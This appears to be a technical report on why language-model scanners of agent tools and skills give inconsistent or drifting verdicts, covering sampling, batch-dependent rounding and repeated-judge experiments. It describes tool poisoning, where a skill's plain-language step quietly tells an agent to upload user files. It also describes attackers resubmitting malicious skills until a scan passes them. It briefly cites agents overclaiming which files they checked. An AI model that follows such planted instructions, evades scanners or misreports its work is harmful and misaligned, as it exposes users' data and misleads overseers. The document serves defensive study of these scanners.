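# Inconsistent and drifting verdicts from language-model scanners of agent tools

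## How agent tools are scanned and what a changing verdict means

An AI agent is a language model that can act by reading files, running commands and calling outside services. Much of what it can do comes from agent tools, which are functions, servers or skill packages that an agent can call or load, together with the text that describes them. Registries are public catalogues that accept and distribute tools from outside authors, some of whom are attackers. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, revealed in February 2026, in which attackers put hundreds of malicious tools on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent.

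Many registries scan the tools that authors submit, and many scanners use a language model for part of the assessment. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a registry that scans an unchanged file twice may pass it the first time and block it the second. The verdict may also change when the registry replaces the model.

### Why a description can do harm

Most published tools are either Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools or skills. MCP is a standard for connecting language models to outside systems. An MCP tool sits on a server and has a name, a plain-language description and a list of expected inputs. The model can find and call it without being told to. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills are loaded.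 At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any request. When a skill looks relevant, the agent reads its main file, SKILL.md, and then opens other files as the task requires.

In both forms, a stranger's text becomes part of the instructions that steer the agent. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to review changes to a tool description as strictly as changes to a system prompt, because either can change what the agent does.

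Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheet files. Its steps are ordinary except the last, which tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". That sentence is enough for the attack to work without any malicious code. A person skimming the folder would probably take it for a quality check, but the agent may carry it out with all the access the user has given it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described the same trick in MCP tool descriptions and named it tool poisoning. The attack works partly because many programs show the user a shortened description and give the model the full one.

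### From submission to verdict

A scanner is software that inspects a submitted tool and returns findings and a verdict. Suppose someone submits the spreadsheet skill to a registry.

The scanner usually starts with fixed rules, which search the files for known patterns such as code that collects passwords or a command that downloads a script and runs it. Rules run quickly and take little computation. In *SkillSieve* (2026), they clear about 86% of skills, so a language model reads only the suspicious remainder. But rules are poor at detecting attacks written in ordinary prose. Yang and colleagues tested the rules in Cisco's *Skill Scanner* on a set whose malicious skills rely on natural language, and the rules caught 7.5% of them. With a language model added, the same scanner caught 96.8%.

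That model, called the judge, reads the submission or the findings about it and assesses the risk. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) runs several scanners first and passes their results to a judge, while other designs give the judge the files. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* (2025) similarly combines rules with a judge to check MCP tools, and marks each tool safe or unsafe.

Next, the scanner turns findings into a score. NVIDIA's published scale for *SkillSpector* assigns 50 points to a critical finding, 25 to high, 10 to medium and 5 to low, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score of 20 or less means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything above 50 means "do not install".

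Suppose the spreadsheet skill includes a script and the scanner reports three findings: an instruction to send data out (high), a transmission to an outside address (medium), and a mismatch between the skill's stated and actual behavior (medium). The findings total 45 points, which the multiplier raises to 58.5, and the verdict is "do not install". The mismatch check depends on the language model. If the model doesn't report the mismatch on another run, the total is 35 points, the score is 45.5, and the verdict drops to "caution" even though the files are the same.

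The verdict is the decision that follows from a scan, such as pass, warn or block. It is separate from the score, and the two can conflict even within one model's answer. *SkillScreen* (2026) asked its judges for both a yes-or-no answer on whether a skill was malicious and a probability that it was. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, the two disagreed on 242 of 1,947 records in one dataset (12%) and on 253 of 1,384 in another (18%). For those records, the verdict a developer gets depends on which field they read. *SkillVetBench* (2026) keeps its verdict and risk scores separate because a single combined number would hide the cases where they disagree.

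The last step is to act on the verdict. By default, *SkillGate* (2026), which screens skills on the user's own machine, blocks a skill judged malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines a suspicious one at 0.5 or above and only warns below that. Registries can similarly list a tool, list it with a warning, hold it for review or block it. ClawHub shows users a status for each release, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* cautions that even a "Pass" does not replace the user's own judgement.

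Some registries do no scanning. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at two skill marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry for MCP servers leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings.

### How often a scanner is right

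A false positive is a benign tool that the scanner blocks, and a false negative is a malicious tool that it lets through. If a scanner checks 10 malicious tools and 90 benign ones, and blocks 8 of the malicious tools and 4 of the benign ones, it has produced 4 false positives and 2 false negatives.

Precision is the share of blocked tools that were malicious, here 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of malicious tools that the scanner blocked, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73. The false-positive rate is the share of benign tools that the scanner blocked, 4 out of 90, or about 4%.

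Of the six scanners that Yang and colleagues tested on 1,477 skills, a community tool called skill-vetter had the highest F1, at 0.943. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. Those rates are good for a test set in which most skills are malicious, but malicious skills are much rarer in real registries. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. At skill-vetter's rates, a scan of that collection would block roughly 146 malicious skills and about 6,200 benign ones, so only around 2% of the blocked skills would be malicious. The true figure could well be higher, since the benign skills in the test include some that earlier researchers had mistaken for malicious ones and that are presumably harder than average to classify. But when malicious tools are this rare, even a small false-positive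 rate produces far more false alarms than catches.

In live registries, precision is much easier to estimate than recall. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, a precision of 0.65. Nobody reviewed the rest by hand, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

All such figures depend on which verdicts researchers count as a block and which skills they count as malicious. Yang and colleagues counted only outright blocks, so they recorded a skill as passed if a scanner merely called it "suspicious". Careful reviewers disagree about what is malicious. When the same team rechecked the 157 confirmed skills, it agreed that 95 were malicious and reclassified the others as benign, risky or suspicious.

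### Error, run-to-run variation and drift

A verdict is wrong when it disagrees with the truth about the tool. Showing that it is wrong requires a trusted label, usually from a human reviewer.

A verdict is inconsistent if it disagrees with another verdict from the same unchanged scanner on identical input. This is called run-to-run variation, and a second scan can detect it without a ground-truth label. Cisco offers an option to repeat the language-model analysis several times and keep the findings that a majority of runs agree on, which is useful only if runs can differ.

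A verdict has drifted when it changes permanently because someone replaced the model, the prompt, the rules or the software that serves the model. Drift can be an improvement, as when a new model blocks a malicious skill that the old one always passed.

Accuracy and consistency are independent of each other, as ten imaginary scans of one malicious skill show:

| | Same verdict every time | Verdict changes between runs |
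|---|---|---|
| Right on average | 10 blocks | 8 blocks, 2 passes |
| Wrong on average | 10 passes | 2 blocks, 8 passes |

ClawHub's own rule engine, which uses no language model, belongs in the bottom-left cell. Yang and colleagues rebuilt it from its source code, reran it on six skills with published reports, and reproduced the original decisions and supporting findings every time. On their test set, the engine blocked 66 of 886 malicious skills. The same version would presumably pass the other 820 again on a rescan.

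The top-right cell is harder to spot because the usual measures average over it. In the earlier example, a scan caught eight of ten malicious submissions. One scanner might miss the same two on every run, while another might have a one-in-five chance of missing each of the ten, so that different ones get through each time. Average recall is 0.80 for both, and their F1 scores would hardly differ. But the first scanner blocks the same eight skills however often an attacker resubmits them, while the second gives all ten a new chance of being listed on each attempt. When Yang and colleagues repeated their scans with real scanners, F1 mostly held steady while many individual verdicts changed.

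Variation between runs can also look like drift. Suppose a scanner blocks a skill on 80% of runs, and an update doesn't change that rate. One scan before the update and one after will still give different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Distinguishing variation from drift requires repeated scans both before and after the update.

All of these comparisons assume that the submission has stayed the same, but sometimes it has changed. Microsoft describes an attack in which the developer of an approved invoice tool quietly edits its description without changing its name or user-facing summary. A new verdict on the edited text reflects neither variation nor drift, because the scanner's input has changed.

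### Who is affected

Users bear the direct risk when a scanner passes a malicious tool. Data theft accounted for 89.8% of the malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, and an agent that follows a malicious instruction can use its own access to the user's files and accounts. Users can't tell from a reported "pass" whether the tool would pass a hundred runs or passed one by chance.

False positives hurt honest publishers. Yang and colleagues collected scan reports for about 84,500 ClawHub skills and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. In their own tests, a skill that makes phone calls was blocked for sending its access key to the service that issued it. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) page for a security-audit skill gives a milder verdict, "suspicious" with medium confidence, but the guidance below it describes the skill as apparently legitimate. The skill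 was flagged because it mentions an outside threat database without explaining how it gets access. A publisher in this position cannot tell from a single scan whether to rewrite the documentation or request another scan.

Attackers resubmit malicious skills to registries, and if a scanner's verdicts vary, each copy has another chance to pass. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, a count that includes copies of the same skill under new names or new authors. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

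Auditors may later ask, perhaps after a theft, why a registry listed a harmful tool. The scanner may have consistently misjudged the tool, the tool may have passed on only one run in five, or an older model may have approved it when the current one would reject it. Each cause requires a different fix, and auditors can identify the cause only if the registry kept the exact files and a record of which scanner and model produced the verdict.

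## Why the same model can answer the same input differently

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler uses those scores to pick the next token. Two runs on the same submission can diverge because the sampler picks differently from the same scores, or because the scores themselves differ slightly. Most of what follows comes from engineers who run language models for many purposes, none of whom tested a tool scanner. But the mechanisms don't depend on what the text is about, so they apply to judges that read skills or MCP tool descriptions.

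### Random choice of tokens

The sampler turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The sampler then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a judge must answer with one word, "block" or "pass". The chance of "block" is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where gap is the score of "block" minus the score of "pass" and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, a gap of 2 is a clear preference for blocking, but the judge still passes the skill in about 12% of scans. With a gap of only 0.02, it passes the skill in about half of them.

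| Lead of "block" over "pass" | Chance of a pass at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 49.5% | 49.0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which a judge scored each item five times. The typical spread among the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1.

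If a developer doesn't set the temperature, the model runs at the provider's default, which is usually above zero. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that called its judge without setting a temperature. The judge therefore ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and borderline items passed on some runs and failed on others.

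Models can still answer the same input differently at temperature zero, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that this setting removes the variation "at least theoretically". In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models' decisions about whether to refuse harmful requests flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

### Addition that depends on order

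The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, gives an example using a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the format rounds to 1,250.

How much is lost depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model's scores are calculated from a great many such sums.

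The lab points out that chance timing on the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, normally doesn't change the order of addition in the calculations that produce a model's scores. As a check, it multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result matched to the last bit. Timing is the usual explanation for a change in order between two runs because a GPU has many cores working at once. Some GPU programs do add the cores' results in whatever order they finish, so their totals can vary by chance.

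The lab's own explanation is batching. A server with many users processes their requests in groups because GPUs are much more efficient that way, and the size of a group depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to compute a sum depends on the size of the group. In a large group, each core can take some of the requests and do their sums from start to finish. In a small group, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which adds the same numbers in a different order.

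To show the effect, the lab multiplied the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, then multiplied the whole matrix and took the first row of the result. The two answers would be equal in exact arithmetic, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The example exaggerates the effect because its inputs produce products of up to a million that mostly cancel out. In a working model, reordering usually changes only the last few units of precision, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

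Batch invariance means that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Most serving software lacks it by default. A registry that scans a skill at a quiet hour and again at a busy one can therefore get different scores. The server would give identical results if all of its users sent the same requests with the same timing, but the registry controls only its own request. The lab expects the same problem on servers that use chips other than GPUs.

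The lab tested how much this matters by sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

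The lab then replaced the model's kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, with batch-invariant versions that always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. The lab reduced that to 42 seconds with a better kernel.

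### From one token to the verdict

A rounding difference changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run, the top tokens were all the same, so batching was the cause.

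All 62 changes in the top token were at positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. These near-ties made up 4.3% of positions, and even there the top token changed less than 5% of the time.

The largest shift in that test was 0.086. For a judge that answers with a single word, rounding on that scale could overturn a lead of 0.02 but not a lead of 2, so batch effects would change the verdict only for skills that were already borderline.

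Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, though, so a small difference can grow. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so after a single change the model is continuing a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again batched as they would be on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But when they did differ, most diverged almost immediately after the first mismatched token.

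Suppose the judge is describing the spreadsheet skill that uploads the user's file for "validation". It has written "the last step sends the file to", and the tokens "a" and "an" are nearly tied, so rounding can decide which comes next. On one run the sentence continues "a validation service", which makes the judge more likely to go on to describe the upload as a quality check. On another it continues "an outside address", which makes the judge more likely to describe the upload as data theft. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, "block" might trail by 2 on the first run and lead by 2 on the second. Rounding errors are too small to reverse a gap of that size directly, but they can change the verdict by changing an earlier word that it depends on.

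Many divergences are harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and two differently worded analyses of a skill often reach the same verdict. These engineering studies count changed tokens and texts, so a registry can't learn from them how many of its verdicts would change.

Longer reasoning gives rounding more chances to change a token. If every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 200-token explanation would contain at least one change about 32% of the time, and a 2,000-token explanation about 98% of the time. These figures are rough, because near-ties cluster in some texts and the rate depends on the model and server. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a small model on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the written answers in their baseline differed somewhere between batch sizes of 1 and 32. Gond and colleagues, using a larger model, found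 that more than half of requests finished without any correction for batch effects.

Scanners that work as agents have a further problem because their judge chooses what to examine. One changed token in a file name or command can change what it looks at next. If the judge opens a helper script on one run but stops after SKILL.md on the next, the two verdicts are based on different files, even though the registry submitted the same folder both times. Scanners that add up findings have a similar problem because one missing finding can lower the verdict, as in the earlier scoring example.

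Rounding also affects verdicts above temperature zero because it shifts the probabilities the sampler draws from, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. For a one-word verdict, the effect is small. At temperature 1, a shift of 0.05 in the gap between the pass and fail logits changes the chance of a pass by at most about 1.25 percentage points. A registry that runs its judge at temperature 1 should deal with the sampling before the rounding.

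### Number formats, hardware and multiple chips

The size of the rounding differences depends on the number format. Most servers use 16-bit numbers, often in a format called bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits than the alternative, float16. In another comparison by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, also over 32,640 positions, batching changed the top token 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in float16 and never in 32-bit numbers. Switching to 32 bits is therefore a crude remedy that takes about twice the memory and computation. It doesn't guarantee the same top token, because about 95% of the gaps between the top two scores still changed slightly, and a larger model or a longer test might have shown a changed token.

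Quantisation stores a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, in fewer bits to save memory. A quantised copy gives somewhat different scores from the original, but quantisation alone doesn't make the copy's scores vary from run to run. Scores vary when some requests go to the original and others to the copy, which can happen when a registry uses a model through several providers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open models have performed differently at different providers, and gives quantisation and serving software as likely reasons.

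Results also depend on the chip and on software versions. Batch-invariant kernels may not produce the same numbers on a different model of GPU, so some verdicts may drift, changing permanently, when a registry moves its judge to new machines.

The effect of hardware can be irregular enough to make a test misleading. On one NVIDIA chip, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching altered more than half of the score gaps when inputs were 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. It altered none at a batch size of 32, and none at any batch size they tried when inputs were 512 tokens long. An engineer who tested a judge only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that it was perfectly repeatable. Tests of a scanner therefore need submissions of many lengths, sent under realistic load.

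Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip computes part of a sum and the chips then combine their parts. The order of this addition can also vary. Gond and colleagues note that a common method, in which the chips pass partial sums around a ring, adds them in an order that depends on where a request sits in the batch. Other methods keep the order fixed.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Their answers can vary more because a tiny numerical difference may send a token to a different subnetwork. Caching can also cause variation. To save time, servers store the intermediate results for recently processed text, such as the fixed instructions that a scanner sends with every submission. Unless the software is designed to prevent it, the order of additions can differ between cached and freshly processed text.

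### Seeds and missing temperature settings

A seed is a number that starts the sampler's random-number generator. With the same seed, the sampler makes the same sequence of random draws, but the seed does not control the scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains in its discussion of AI agents that seeding deals with randomness in sampling, while removing differences caused by batching requires changes to the serving software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still produced occasional differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions.

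So a judge that runs above temperature zero needs both a fixed seed and batch-invariant serving to repeat its verdicts. Even then, the seed only repeats one random draw. If a malicious skill has a 12% chance of passing, it will pass every scan under about one seed in eight, and the registry cannot tell from a single verdict whether it chose one of those seeds.

Many of the strongest hosted models no longer let developers set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set their temperature. Some of OpenAI's smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna, do offer "none", but a registry that used it would have a judge that doesn't reason before it answers.

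Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and warns that some values return an error. Reasoning is always on in these models, so a scanner that uses one generates a long text by random sampling, and random differences can accumulate over the length of that text.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. The request still succeeds, so no error alerts the developer. An auditor could therefore read in a scanner's configuration file that the temperature is zero and believe it, even though the setting has no effect.

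### Deterministic serving and its cost

A registry that wants full control has to either run an open model on machines it controls or find a provider that offers deterministic serving. vLLM and SGLang, the two best-known open-source serving programs, have a deterministic mode based on batch-invariant kernels.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. The *Batch Invariance* page lists support for NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward and for some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version required NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer. The developers have tested the mode on several dozen models, including some quantised ones and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It also works when a model runs across several chips, except for models with certain unusual dimensions.

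Such modes need testing on the hardware that will run them. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by the engineer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared ordinary generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. With the mode switched on, both methods should have produced identical text, but the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips and passed on other hardware.

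SGLang's deterministic mode is off by default. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, a seed works without the mode, but the batch-invariant kernels require it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. Gond and colleagues independently measured a throughput loss of 24% to 36%, depending on the workload.

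The slowdown can be greater on a shared server, because the mode applies to the whole batch. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them in the usual fast way. It replays them in a separate pass that always processes the same number of tokens and so always adds numbers in the same order. If the replay produces the same tokens, LLM-42 releases them. At the first mismatch, it keeps the replay's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. Only requests that need determinism go through the replay. In the test with one such request out of 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

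If a registry's judge shares a server with other work, LLM-42's selective approach could save a lot of time. If the server only runs scans, every request needs determinism and the advantage shrinks, although even then LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. LLM-42 is a research prototype, and its speed has been measured on only one fairly small model. It also can't reuse cached results between requests, which would slow down a scanner that sends the same long instructions every time.

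The slowdown probably matters less to registries than to chat services, because a publisher can usually wait a few more seconds for a verdict. A small registry could even process submissions one at a time, which removes the variation in batch size but greatly reduces throughput. A bigger problem is that all of these methods require control over the serving software, which rules out the proprietary models that many registries might prefer as judges.

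Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the variation by changing the model instead of the server, training it to leave a wider gap between its top two tokens. Changed tokens fell by 35%, and the share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. They could train only very small models, and more than a third of answers still varied, so the method is not yet a substitute for deterministic serving.

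### Repeatable but not necessarily correct

With deterministic serving, an unchanged scanner gives an unchanged file the same verdict every time. An attacker can't get a different result by resubmitting an identical copy, and an auditor can reproduce an old decision. But a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. ClawHub's rule engine was just as repeatable, and it missed most of the malicious skills in testing. Thinking Machines Lab made its 1,000 answers identical by using kernels that fix the order of addition, and that order had nothing to do with which answer was best.

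Deterministic inference hides how close a verdict was, although the claim in the full title of *Stochastic CHAOS* that "deterministic inference kills" is overblown for a security scanner. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, a skill for which "block" leads by 2 and a skill for which it leads by 0.02 both get blocked on every scan. Repeated scans at a higher temperature would split almost evenly on the second skill, and a registry could then send it to a human reviewer. An attacker can also get the second skill through more easily, because rewording a sentence creates a new input, and a small change in the scores may be enough to turn a permanent block into a permanent pass.

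## Controlled experiments that repeat a language-model judge

Engineering tests mostly count changed words, but in other experiments researchers give a judge the same input many times and record how often its verdict changes. Most of these judges grade the output of other AI models, usually by reading a question and two answers, then picking the better answer or declaring a tie. The researchers mainly want to know whether a second run would produce the same ranking of models. Each single verdict matters more to a registry, because it decides whether a tool gets listed.

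In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. They suspected the serving software but could not test this on the hosted models. *Exact on Paper* (2026) confirmed the suspicion for vLLM. Restarting the server changed the wording of 24.56% of the answers but the grade of only 1.38%, and in batch-invariant mode nothing changed.

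### Three ways to count a flip

Researchers define "flip rate" differently, and the choice of definition can change the figure severalfold. Suppose a registry scans 100 skills ten times each. Ninety get the same verdict every time, and the other ten each get eight blocks and two passes.

| Definition of a flip | One skill with 8 blocks and 2 passes | All 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that differ from the majority verdict | 2 of 10 runs (20%) | 2.0% |
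| Share of pairs of runs that disagree | 16 of 45 pairs (36%) | 3.6% |
| Share of skills whose verdict changes at least once | Changed | 10% |

The share of pairs of runs that disagree is the chance that a rescan contradicts the first scan, so it is the most useful figure for a publisher considering a rescan. The share of skills whose verdict ever changes depends heavily on the number of runs. A skill with a one-in-five chance of passing each run has a 32% chance of changing verdict within two runs, 48% within three and 89% within ten.

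All three measures can give a judge a good score just because it nearly always returns the same verdict. A scanner that blocked a random 5% of submissions on each run would give the same verdict in two runs on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), although its verdicts would be worthless. Malicious tools are rare in real registries, so a low flip rate there may be very weak evidence that a scanner is reliable.

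Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, correct for this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Three open models each judged the same material three times with unchanged settings. On the yes-or-no question of whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the models chose between two chatbots' conversations, even Qwen 3 reached only 0.56, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

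### The effect of temperature

Tamba's study of aisev, the Japanese safety-evaluation program, measured the effect of aisev's missing temperature setting. Disagreement on borderline items reached about 50% over 20 identical runs, which is close to an even split between pass and fail under either of the first two definitions in the table.

Tamba then tried to remove the variation, making 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Lowering the temperature to zero helped, but even when the sampler could take only the top token, one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts. Seven items are too few for a reliable rate, and since all were borderline, the result doesn't show how often ordinary items would change.

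*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used a broader set of 29 tasks, each with two good answers. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. A run counted as a flip if its verdict differed from the majority. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks, and on one of them it split evenly.

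The unequal number of runs exaggerates the improvement a little, because the flip rate tends to be lower in shorter series. A fair coin would average a flip rate of about 44% over 50 tosses and 38% over 10. This can't explain the drop for GPT-4o mini, but it could account for part of the smaller drop. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the inputs were not strictly identical. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first, as GPT-4o mini tended to, would change its verdict just because the order changed.

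The same judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. At temperature 1, a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. A scanner that compares a judge's score with a fixed cut-off could therefore pass a skill on one run and fail it on another if the skill scores near the cut-off.

The evidence is mixed for models that don't let developers lower the temperature. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had four OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times. The GPT-5 models in the test required a temperature of at least 1, and 9.7% of GPT-5 mini's confidence labels for its grades changed between runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, which has no temperature setting, to judge reports by agents that had not opened all the files they were supposed to check. Claude decided whether each agent admitted this, left it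 out or claimed otherwise. It judged 774 reports eight times each, and a single verdict matched the majority for that report 97.7% of the time.

That is encouraging for a registry that has to use such a model, but it doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 was steadier than GPT-5 mini. If the 2.3% of verdicts that dissented each came from a different report, about 18% of the reports would have received inconsistent verdicts.

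### Differences between judges at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran a much larger test of judges at temperature zero. Ten models answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, a standard test for chatbots, and Ayyagari stored the answers so that only the judging could vary. Four judges, run through Google's cloud service, each compared every one of the 5,000 answers with a fixed reference answer ten times. Ayyagari defined the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagreed.

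In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models as judges of safety. They asked the models to pick the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs, which answered prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. They then repeated the test at temperature zero and counted the votes that changed.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 to judge pairs of answers to the 500 questions in a newer edition of Arena-Hard. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss. Under the standard instructions, the judge gives its reasoning before the verdict, and under another version it gives only the verdict.

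These three studies all count disagreements between repeated runs, so their figures are roughly comparable:

| Judge at temperature zero | Items | Flip rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Safety pairs | 0.0% | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 0.13% | Ayyagari |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Arena-Hard | 3.57% | Ayyagari |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena-Hard | 4.94% | Ayyagari |
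| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 5.16% | Ayyagari |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | Newer Arena-Hard | 5.6% | Yorke |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Safety pairs | 5.7% | Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Newer Arena-Hard | 21.2% | Yorke |

On the same comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself about 40 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. The ratio was similar on a second test with 8,050 comparisons, where the rates were 9.71% for Sonnet and 0.24% for Haiku. Caching may explain some of that gap. Ayyagari did not turn it off, and if the cloud service returned stored verdicts for some of Haiku's repeats, Haiku would look steadier than it is. Caching may also have made all four of Ayyagari's rates too low.

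A model's size doesn't predict how stable its verdicts are. In the safety test, the large version of Llama 3 changed 4.2% of its votes and the small version changed 0.3%. A registry therefore has to measure its own flip rate, because it can't infer the rate from published figures for another model or from its judge's general ability.

The high rate for GPT-4.1 is probably due partly to the questions. Yorke compared two closely matched models, so the test contained many near-ties, while Ayyagari's ten models varied more in strength. But the instructions clearly mattered too, since 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed in the four setups that asked for reasoning first, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the four that asked only for a verdict. This fits the engineers' finding that one changed word can change what follows in a long text, although the shorter instructions also left out other steps, such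 as writing a reference answer.

Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 gave steadier verdicts, but it declared ties on 43.5% of questions, compared with 18.5% with reasoning. The experiment did not test whether the steadier verdicts were more accurate, so it does not establish that a registry should stop its judge from reasoning.

### Flips gather on close calls

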